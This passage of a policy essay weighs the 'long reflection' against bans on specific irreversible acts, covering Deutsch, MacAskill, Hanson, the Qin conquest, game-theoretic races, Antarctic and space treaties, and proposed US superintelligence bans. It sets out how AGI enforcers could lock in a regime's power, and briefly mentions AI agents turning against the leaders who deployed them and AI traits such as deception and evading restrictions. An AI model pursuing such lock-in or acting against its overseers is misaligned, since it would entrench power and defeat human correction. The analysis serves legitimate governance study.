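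The objection applies to survival as a way of keeping options open, and much less to a ban on lock-in. One commenter under the forum post complained that its title might lead readers to conclude that trying to preserve option value never works. If the danger is that careless or cruel people take permanent control, Gloor's argument supports preventing that. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post also quotes, observes that if people settle space before reflecting together, the distances between settlements could make it very hard for them to coordinate against suffering, which is a reason to postpone the launches.

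Another commenter asked whose options people would be keeping open. Someone who keeps her own options open can expect to use them roughly as she would wish, but she cannot expect humanity to use its options as she would wish. The commenter fears that even a reflective civilization might endorse harsh retribution, or risk enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits. He imagines machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips but first hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

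Better institutions would only partly remove this worry. Elections and free debate help people correct what they come to see as mistakes, so a society that never saw its cruelty as a mistake would let it continue. But the victims and their allies would at least be free to object, which they could not count on under the guardians.

### Deutsch's rule

David Deutsch comes closest to reducing all of morality to error correction. The quotation site Quotewise quotes him as asking whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes might be "the only moral imperative", and whether all other moral truths might follow from it. The podcaster Brett Hall more confidently presents the rule as a new basis for morality.

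Deutsch's rule protects the ability to correct mistakes rather than a set of possible futures. He thinks people can add to their options as well as use them up. In a passage from his book on Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes* page, he says that creating new options is the most important part of making a decision. A society that gives up one possible future but learns quickly might therefore end up with more options than one that preserves every future it started with.

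Deutsch does not appear to have discussed the long reflection, so the applications that follow are inferences from his rule.

The rule clearly counts against acts that would cause human extinction or a dictatorship that cannot be removed, and defenders of the long reflection can say that these are the acts they want to prevent. The rule gives them weaker grounds for preventing the launch of a single ship to another star, as does the narrow rule that Popper's paradoxes support.

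Critics can use the rule just as easily against the pause. If nobody could remove the authority enforcing the pause, it would violate the rule from the first day, whatever options it preserved. Several of Deutsch's other views also support the case against a pause. In another of the extracts on Goodreads, he argues that plans to prevent foreseeable disasters eventually fail and cannot deal with unforeseeable ones at all. To prepare for the unforeseeable ones, he wants rapid scientific progress and as much wealth as possible, and a general pause might provide neither.

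In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that most past societies stayed stable by destroying creativity. The Enlightenment found a better way, which he calls, following Popper, "traditions of criticism", customs that people keep so that they can change everything else. A long reflection that consisted mainly of such customs would suit him well, but one that depended on preventing change would look more like the older method of destroying creativity.

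Critics could borrow another argument from Naval's interview *David Deutsch* (2023). The interviewer recalls Deutsch's claim that the precautionary principle, which tells people to avoid untested risks, refutes itself, because civilization has never followed the principle and starting to follow it would be an untested risk. A worldwide pause of ten thousand years would be untested as well. Settling another star and living alongside superintelligent machines for ten thousand years are also untested, so the argument gives no reason to prefer them to the pause.

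Since both sides can appeal to Deutsch's rule, it cannot settle the matter unless people also estimate the risks. Suppose, again for illustration, that without a ban there is a 10% chance that somebody permanently destroys the means of correcting mistakes. A ban reduces this to 2%, but there is also a 5% chance that its enforcers do the same thing. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk with the ban is

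1 − 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 7%

and someone who follows Deutsch's rule should support the ban. If the enforcers are 10% likely to make themselves irremovable, the total rises to about 12%, and the same person should oppose it.

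## What would happen without coordination

The last calculation assumed a 10% chance that, without a ban, somebody would permanently destroy the means of correcting mistakes. That number was illustrative, and critics and defenders of the long reflection disagree about the real one. Critics tend to expect uncoordinated societies to go on arguing, competing and copying each other's successes, in which case a ban would mainly add a new danger. Defenders expect a race and fear that the winner will lock in the future for everyone else.

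### The case against laissez-faire

MacAskill thinks that under complete laissez-faire, cultural evolution would determine how the future goes. In passages that Overcoming Bias quotes, he says one culture can displace others by conquering them, attracting more immigrants, coping better with a new environment or having more children. None of these makes a culture's values better. He worries most about conquest, because the ideologies that bring the greatest military power and try to eliminate their competition would suppress all the rest.

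Hanson objects that MacAskill conflates takeover by one power with long competition among many. MacAskill's warning about warlike ideologies describes competition that ends in a takeover.

MacAskill cites historical purges as evidence. His Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) repeats several examples from his book. Pope Innocent III began a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. In England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass.

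These cases show that rulers often try to wipe out rival values. They are weaker evidence that one ideology ends up suppressing all the others. England changed its official religion soon after Mary died. The Catholic Church destroyed the Cathars, but it lost much of northern Europe to the Protestants within two centuries of the Cathars' disappearance.

### The Hundred Schools and the Qin conquest

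MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when Confucians, Mohists, Legalists and others competed for influence among warring states. Schliesser thinks the absence of an empire helped these schools. He sees the same mixture of war and intellectual fertility in Renaissance Italy, and perhaps in the India of Kautilya, an ancient writer on statecraft. He also mentions more peaceful sources of pluralism. Max Weber traced it to the division of labor, and Plato to the variety of human passions that flourish in a democracy.

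Later events in China support MacAskill's argument better. In the fourth century BC, the western state of Qin adopted Legalist reforms that rewarded farmers for grain and soldiers for enemy heads. By 221 BC it had conquered all its rivals. Eight years later its chief minister, Li Si, had officials burn the other states' histories and privately owned copies of the classics and the philosophical schools' writings. He spared books on medicine, divination and farming, and let the court's scholars keep their copies. The historian Sima Qian wrote about a century later that the emperor also had some 460 scholars killed, though many modern historians doubt this.

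So the ideology that was best at producing soldiers won and suppressed the rest. The First Emperor expected his successors to rule for ten thousand generations, but the dynasty collapsed within four years of his death in 210 BC. The Han dynasty kept much of the Qin administration but later made Confucian texts the basis of official education, where they remained important until the twentieth century. The Mohists disappeared as an organized school. The Qin conquest helped end China's pluralism, but the conquerors did not choose what replaced it.

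A single case can show that competition between states may end in an empire that stifles debate, but not how often that happens. Europe's states fought each other for more than a thousand years after Rome fell, and none conquered all the others. The Chinese case also supports both men, since debate flourished while there were several states and narrowed when there was only one.

The Qin case also shows that pluralism may itself need coordination. Qin's rivals formed alliances against it several times, including in 318 and 241 BC, but the alliances fell apart, partly because Qin offered individual members separate deals. Schliesser wants institutions that prevent empires. For these to succeed where the alliances failed, states would have to keep their promises to each other even when they expected to gain by breaking them, though they would not need a single authority above them.

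### How AI could make control last

The First Emperor faced three problems common to rulers who want to control the distant future. He died, he could not choose the next generation's values, and the institutions he left behind did not carry out his wishes. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, could solve all three.

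His main mechanism comes from *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Suppose that one government, company or alliance dominates the world militarily and wants its constitution to last forever. It could proceed in four steps:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts this AGI in charge, or designs all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
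3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the AGIs doing the enforcing learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

The fourth step has no precedent. MacAskill compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court. A country could take all these steps within its own borders without ruling the world. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty this way, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty.

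Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a sharp drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Their definition includes cases where rulers could change their minds but almost certainly won't. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for cases where events could easily have gone differently but will affect the value of the future for about as long as civilization lasts.

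Other technologies would weaken error correction more directly. Popper's dictator governs badly because he doesn't hear his subjects' complaints. If a regime could design its citizens' preferences, they would approve of it and have no complaints, so it would not need to spy on them. MacAskill thinks this could happen even without a dictator. If moral progress depends on new generations rejecting their parents' mistakes, then well-meaning parents could end it by choosing their children's values. People might also alter their own minds, for example to make themselves permanently certain of their religion.

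MacAskill also expects rulers to face fewer surprises. Inventions, droughts and foreign armies have brought down many regimes. A society with superintelligent advisers, no foreign rivals and almost nothing left to invent would avoid most of these shocks. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest.

Nobody would need all of these tools at the start. A government that has secured its power for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that the risk halves with each new period. The chance that it never loses power is

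0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%

Ord's existential security follows the same reasoning, but for a civilization instead of a regime. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 35%, and it keeps falling toward zero after that. The regime therefore needs each period to be both longer and safer than the last.

### Whether anyone could take over

Hanson doubts that immortal agents would keep stable values or that one of them would take over. In his Overcoming Bias review, he points out that companies, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing it, and it stops working if they neglect it. He also finds it easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with each other, as bacteria do. He thinks a single power could impose its values everywhere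 only if one AI's abilities made a very sudden jump, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects the winner to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

His examples are good evidence against the claim that immortality is enough. They are weaker evidence against the four steps, because a company cannot reload its founders to check whether its current managers agree with them. But this check might be less reliable than it sounds, because a reloaded Madison would have no opinion on AI until somebody explained it to him, and the explanation might change how he read the Constitution. The first step also requires people to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

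His doubts about takeover are harder to answer. Goldstein and Salib (2026) develop a similar objection in *Liberalism Forever*. They observe that no institution has ever had the uncontested military and economic dominance that *AGI and Lock-In* assumes. They think the important question is how an institution could gain such dominance, which depends more on politics than on the durability of software. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist largely to prevent it. They see no obvious reason why the members of a pluralist society would agree to consolidate power permanently, when ordinary contracts and laws already let them make commitments of various strengths. They add that AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders who deployed them.

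Goldstein and Salib would instead keep markets and democracy and adapt them as problems arise. They liken people who warn of lock-in to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth but didn't foresee the welfare state. They expect democracy's ability to correct errors to become more valuable, since the future is more uncertain than the past and long-lived rulers could entrench bad policies for longer. They also suggest that liberal societies have already spent centuries reflecting on what is valuable. If that is what the long reflection means, they are unsure what its supporters want to add.

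Goldstein and Salib even doubt that value lock-in would matter much, because markets serve people's preferences whether or not anyone is virtuous. This is the weakest part of their case, because if a regime can design its citizens to like what it gives them, satisfied preferences no longer show that anything is going well. They concede that lock-in is more worrying if welfare is something other than getting what one wants.

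The political argument also depends on AGI emerging in liberal democracies, where a would-be dictator would have to overcome courts, voters and rival companies. Those institutions constrain a government at home, but they do much less to stop it from dominating other countries and nothing to restrain a rival government that doesn't have them.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson considers how a country could dominate without conquest. After AGI, the leading country's economy might grow faster the larger it became, until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. He is fairly convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the technologies the leader had worked hard to develop. He tentatively concludes that the United States or China could outgrow everyone else, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from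 spreading. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips. So the kind of race that defenders of the long reflection fear would also need a good deal of coordination by the leader.

### A lasting lead in space

Space could give the leader another advantage, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill warns that a country or company that captured the rest could outgrow its rivals without any military action. He suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting such seizures of resources. Forethought's Davidson, however, thinks seizing resources in space could let an already dominant country stay dominant, but would create dominance only if the contest were winner-takes-all, for example if a country with 60% of the world's output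 could get over 90% of the solar system.

The EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives reasons why competitors might race to collect the Sun's energy. It considers a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids to build panels, and the panels would power more machines, so growth would start slowly and end very fast. In an earlier plan that the post describes, 99% of the mining takes place in the last 4 years out of 31. The post estimates that a competitor who started 4 years late would need about 80 times the initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million. Competitors could also shade each other's panels by building closer to the Sun.

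The author gives such a project only about a 20% chance of staying secret, and even then not for long. One commenter argued that if a one-year lead were decisive, rivals with the same technology would know this and not wait a year. Another compared today's space industry to a medieval blacksmith who hopes to build a modern battery factory, and pointed out that a program large enough to close the gap would be hard to hide. The figures show how much a head start would help, but it is doubtful that anyone could get one.

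One country already has a large lead in getting to space. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), the American company SpaceX launches nearly 80% of all payload, a degree of control over a strategic transport technology that recalls the East India Company's. In a podcast introduced by Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed why the American share of launch capacity could reach about 99% once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying. They asked whether the United States could then lock its rivals out. Those rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. They also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but not to use it.

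For now, other countries can still reach space. The Belfer Center describes a contest in which many states have their own missions and launchers, although the first to arrive somewhere may gain influence over others' later access to it.

Beyond the solar system, the outcome depends on whether star systems are easy to defend. If they are, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, and MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that the scramble to claim them might come surprisingly early. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies too. If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, the most powerful groups at that time would get nearly all of them, while an auction would favor the richest.

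Goldstein and Salib accept a finders-keepers rule because they expect trade to reallocate whatever the first owners claim. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither of their companies dominates the world market today. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse worry that there might be little to trade if each owner just wants as much matter and energy as possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that owners could still gain by specializing and by sharing inventions that use resources better.

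The example of Rockefeller weakens the argument in one respect. His company, Standard Oil, lost its dominance partly because the US Supreme Court in 1911 upheld an order to break it up, and the company could not resist the government. The owner of a few million easily defended star systems could ignore such an order. Trade might still move resources to better uses, but only on terms that the owner accepted.

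Without coordination, pluralism will probably last as long as latecomers can copy the leader's technology and reach the resources the leader wants. Both conditions hold today, though chip controls and American launch capacity weaken them somewhat.

### The assurance argument as a game

MacAskill argues that a ban on lock-in would remove the reason to race. A two-player game shows when this is true. Each side chooses to restrain itself or to race, and the table gives the payoff to the side choosing.

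| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 or 5 | 1 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3, and let p be the probability that the other side restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, so restraint is at least as good as racing when p is 50% or more. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because neither side wants to race if it is sure enough that the other won't. Two peaceful governments could still race because each doubted the other.

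If racing alone yields 5, assurance that the other side will show restraint doesn't make restraint rational. When the other side shows restraint with probability p, racing has an expected payoff of 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always 1 more than the 4p from restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Restraint becomes rational only if racing brings a penalty greater than 1, whoever applies it.

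MacAskill's argument amounts to saying that a ban on lock-in can turn the second game into the first. Permanent control is a large part of what the winner gets, so ruling it out might reduce the payoff from 5 to 3. But this happens only if the players believe in the ban. Let q be the probability that it holds. Racing alone is then worth 5 − 2q on average, and restraint is rational when

p × q ≥ 0.5

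If two governments were each 70% confident in the ban and 70% confident in the other's restraint, their combined confidence would be 49%, just short of the threshold. The argument is more fragile than it first appears because doubts about the ban and doubts about the rival compound.

A ban could also make losing less terrible, since the loser might recover. Suppose holding back while the other side races is worth 0.5 instead of 0, and everyone is sure that the ban will hold. Then each side needs to be only a third confident that the other will hold back for restraint to be worthwhile.

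The game also shows why lock-in makes rivalry more dangerous than usual. Rivals who expect to meet again can punish each other for breaking a truce, even without an outside authority. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, and each side will race forever once the other has raced. A side that breaks the truce gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in every later round, so keeping the truce is rational if each round has at least a 25% chance of being followed by another. A permanent victory would end the game, so the winner would not be punished for breaking the truce.

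Making a deal before anyone knows who is ahead may help. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a case in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while both are unsure who might otherwise dominate. Suppose 100 units are at stake, a race would destroy 10 of them, and the winner would take the rest. Two equally matched countries can each expect 45 from racing, so both should prefer to take 50 each. Once one of them is 90% likely to win, it can expect 81 and has little reason to accept 50. But the deal has to bind the eventual winner, and the more strongly it does so, the closer it comes to being a lock-in itself.

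### Which game the AI rivalry resembles

In late 2026, the rivalry over AI looks more like the game in which racing alone has a payoff of 5 than like the assurance game. Mutual racing is a stable outcome of both games, so the fact that the United States and China are both racing doesn't show which one they are in. The games differ in whether one side would stop if it were certain that the other had, and the US president has suggested that the United States would not. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes Donald Trump saying in July that America's goal must be "to dominate the future", and that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." A government that wants dominance gains the most by racing after its rival has stopped.

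This evidence is weak because presidents exaggerate and Trump's remarks don't show how Chinese leaders value winning. Some Americans also seem to see the payoffs differently. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports that Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, said in July that a treaty with China was starting to look like an option that would have to be considered.

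People who disagree about the game may be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. Suppose that any race, by one side or both, has a 40% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 3 instead of 5, and mutual racing 0.6 instead of 1. Restraint becomes rational for a side that is at least 37.5% confident that the other will hold back. But if the chance of disaster is below 20%, racing is still better whatever the rival does. Two governments in the same rivalry could therefore see different games because they estimate the danger differently, and a warning that both believed might encourage restraint as much as a penalty would.

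In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Transparency would help each side see whether the other was keeping its word, which is most of what cooperation in an assurance game requires. If racing alone still has a payoff of 5, transparency would help mainly by exposing cheaters, and somebody would still have to punish them.

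## Banning specific irreversible acts or pausing civilization

Ord and Hanson agree about more than their exchange suggests. In a 2026 comment under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord complained that Hanson had attacked a straw man, a long reflection that would ban all new technologies and choices until somebody proved them safe or the reflection ended. Ord said that he and MacAskill had never proposed this and were concerned with radical choices, such as building artificial superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy. Hanson had already allowed in 2021 that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think longer about especially important decisions.

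A temporary ban on two named acts would fit both descriptions. But Ord would like the reflection to last thousands of years, while Hanson was thinking of something much shorter. They probably also disagree about whether more acts would be added to the ban over time.

### Ord's examples in 2020 and 2026

Ord is right that he never proposed banning all new technology. In the passage of *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, he wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before they take "each bold and potentially irreversible action". The word "each" implies that people could approve one action while still debating another. In his 2026 comment, he explains that people would put off a technology that might cause an existential catastrophe until they were sure the risk was low, had found a safer version, or had concluded that they could not avoid the risk. They would then adopt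 whichever technologies seemed worth having, without waiting for the reflection to end.

But the passage in the book applies to any action that could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of the future, and its examples are changes to human biology, not superintelligence or starships. Thousands of fertility clinics could take part in changing human biology, while only a large country or company could build a starship. It is unclear from Ord's comment whether he has dropped the biological examples or simply chose different ones.

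Ord also slightly misdescribes Hanson, who objected to preventing practically irreversible change, not to a ban on all new technology. Hanson thinks ordinary choices add up to such change, so Ord cannot answer him just by shortening the list of banned acts. Ord would also have to show that the choices he would still allow won't slowly produce the results he wants the bans to prevent.

### What makes a narrow ban workable

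A narrow ban needs much less power behind it than a general pause, provided it meets four conditions.

People must be able to tell in advance whether the ban covers what they are planning. If they can't, they will either avoid everything that resembles the banned act or ask an official, who then gains power over lawful activities too. People could easily tell whether a ban on launching ships toward other stars applied to their plans, but a ban on "closing off humanity's options" would be too vague.

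It also helps if few groups are able to commit the act. Suppose that each group with the means has a one in a thousand chance of trying it in a given year. The chance that a year will pass without an attempt is 99.5% with five such groups, but less than 1% with 5,000.

To enforce a ban on an irreversible act, others must be able to detect a breach while there is still time to stop it. Discovering a banned starship launch years later would be too late, because nobody could recover the ship the way tax inspectors can recover money from an old fraud.

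Finally, people need a known way to lift the ban, such as an expiry date, a vote, or a safety test that the activity might one day pass. Popper wanted people to be able to remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and they need a similar way to remove bad prohibitions.

A ban can meet these conditions at first and fail them later. In the early 1970s, only specialists could combine genes from different species, but today a student can order custom DNA by mail. Anyone who wants a ban to last for centuries has to expect that more people will become able to break it.

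### Recombinant DNA

Biologists tried a narrow ban in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give strains of bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

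The request was easy to follow because a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment fell into either group, and few laboratories had mastered the technique, which was about two years old. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, though they kept a few experiments off-limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as researchers gained experience. By 1982, American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

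This pause is the best example of a ban that people lifted once they knew more. But it lasted only about seven months, and nobody checked whether laboratories were obeying it. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons program whose scientists went on to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A voluntary pause of a thousand years would have to deal with programs like that one.

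### Antarctica

The ban on mining in Antarctica has lasted much longer. In 1988, governments agreed on rules that could have allowed companies to mine there, but Australia and France refused to ratify them. In 1991, the 26 countries then entitled to vote on Antarctic affairs adopted the Madrid Protocol instead. The protocol, which took effect in 1998, prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

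The mining ban is short and fairly clear, though its exception for research makes its limits less clear. Russian ships have used sound waves to survey the rock beneath the Southern Ocean. Russia calls this research, but some critics suspect it is a search for oil. An actual mine would be hard to hide, because it would need ships, fuel and buildings, and the treaty countries may inspect each other's stations at any time.

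The ban has no expiry date, though many people believe it ends in 2048. From that year, any country with a vote can call a conference to review it. Until then, every voting country must agree to any change. At a review conference, a proposal to change the ban would need a majority of all the parties, including three quarters of the original 26 voting countries. For the change to take effect, three quarters of the current voting countries would have to ratify it, including all of the original 26. Mining would also stay illegal until the countries had binding rules for deciding whether and how to allow it.

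A simple calculation shows how much the last hurdle matters. Suppose that in 2048 each of the original 26 countries is 90% likely to favor a change, independently of the others. The chance that at least 20 of them vote for it, enough for three quarters, is about 99%. The chance that all 26 ratify it is

0.9²⁶ ≈ 6%

so one or two holdouts would probably block a change that nearly everyone wanted. Hanson warned of exactly this kind of veto.

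The negotiators saw the problem, and the United States pressed for a way out. If a review conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect within three years, any country may give notice that it is leaving the protocol, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. The protocol is still hard to change, but the threat of departures gives holdouts a reason to bargain. This works for Antarctica because a mine in one place does not end everyone else's choices. If a ban on an act that one country could commit on behalf of the whole species included the same right, a country could leave after five years and commit the act.

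### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes closest in subject to the long reflection. Article II bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Most countries, including every major space power, have joined the treaty, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

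Governments can easily detect breaches of a ban on claiming territory, because a claim has no effect unless other countries know about it. In 1976, eight countries on the equator declared that they owned the stretches of orbit above them, where communications satellites stay over one spot on the ground. The space powers rejected the claim and went on using the orbit.

Quieter forms of appropriation are harder to judge. In 2015, the United States passed a law that lets American companies own what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. The comparison is reasonable for a few tons of metal but less convincing when a company takes an entire asteroid apart, because nothing is left for anyone else to use.

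The treaty prohibits owning places in space, but it also leaves countries free to explore and use space, so it would not stop anyone from settling Mars or sending a ship to another star. The ban on ownership, if it held, might be enough for those who worry about one group controlling most of the galaxy. Postponing a diaspora, as Ord wishes to do, would require a different rule.

All three arrangements have worked so far, but under easy conditions. Scientists badly wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments, but they only had to wait seven months. Countries have left Antarctica's minerals alone for decades, but ice about two kilometers thick covers most of the land, and there is cheaper ore elsewhere. Nobody could have occupied the Moon in 1967. None of these cases shows that people can keep a ban for centuries when many of them could gain a lot by breaking it.

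### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Superintelligence is a much harder test, because companies are spending enormous sums to build it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, distinguishes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI from a temporary pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would then submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and need its approval before releasing a system to the public.

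The scope of a ban on superintelligence depends on how it defines the term. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most writers reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, so matching them is a low bar. It is also unclear how many tasks make a broad range, and whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

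The bill would go further by banning systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceive people, modify the system's own functions, hack into computers by getting around restrictions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, including for a company's internal use.

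Such a clause makes sense because, if the law applied only to finished superintelligence, officials might discover a breach too late to act. Governments control nuclear weapons similarly, by tracking the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them. Sanders and Casar also use the nuclear comparison to justify their penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

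But plutonium is easier to regulate than the traits in the bill, because inspectors can weigh it and hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry has a use for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. The traits in the bill are matters of degree, and they come with abilities that people want for other reasons. For example, any AI system that can write fiction can also write a convincing lie. In 2022, drug researchers reported that when they told their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it suggested 40,000 within six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, but the clause on weapons, read literally, could cover some of the software that might produce those breakthroughs.

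Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) supports this objection by quoting the sponsors' press release, in which Sanders and Casar said that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. The article adds that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer could go to prison for ignoring a serious risk that a model had one of the listed traits.

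The facts support the objection. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that two disclosures by leading laboratories in September 2026 indicated that AI is increasingly building the next version of itself. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. Whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but, as Reason points out, the ban on automating research has no such qualification.

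The sponsors could reply that they are worried about today's most capable systems and never meant to exempt them. That position is consistent, but it goes much further than banning one future act. It would also affect far more people than the few companies at the frontier, because anyone can download a capable open-weight model and run it at home. A ban on possession would make that a crime if the model had one of the traits.

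The bill does better on the last of the four conditions. "Permanent" here means without an expiry date, and a later Congress could repeal the ban like any other law. The ban would become harder to lift if the United States persuaded other countries to join a treaty, which the bill directs the government to attempt. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says he wants an AI agency and could accept a pause, even one lasting several years, until people know more about regulating and aligning AI.

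### A ban on self-improvement alone

In November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna had announced a similar measure, the Human Control Over AI Act, in September. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), the act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

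The proposals differ in what they would prohibit and in what would end the prohibition:

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | What would end the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligent AI | Repeal |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Developing advanced AI | A federal regulator with safety rules |
| Khanna's bill | Self-improving AI | Federal safeguards |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Recursive self-improvement | "Better control on the situation" |

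Casar's shorter version is closer to the kind of limited slowdown that Hanson allowed, because it covers one activity that only a few companies can do at the frontier. But it would also need to define that activity, and when the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the longer bill. According to Reason, that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

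The difficulty is that self-improvement has no obvious starting point. Suppose AI does a share s of the work of AI research in practically no time, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, which is twice as fast if AI does half the work, five times at 80%, and ten times at 90%. The real gains would be smaller because research has other bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments. No single step in this progression looks like the moment when AI begins to build itself. An engineer lets an AI system fix a bug, then write a program, then suggest an experiment, and each step saves some time.

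Congress could instead ban something that an inspector can check, such as letting AI systems start large training runs without a person's approval. This rule would be clear, but companies could comply by having someone approve every run without reviewing it. A limit on the computing power used for AI research would be harder to evade, but it would also stop harmless research, and it would allow increasingly dangerous work as researchers learned to do more with the same machines. Legislators may have to choose between a clear rule that misses part of the danger and a vague one that covers all of it.

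### Whether a short list can stay short

Recursive self-improvement is a good example of Hanson's point that small choices add up. People could ban it and still get most of the way there through decisions that no one would think of banning. Officials who noticed this would want to ban those decisions too.

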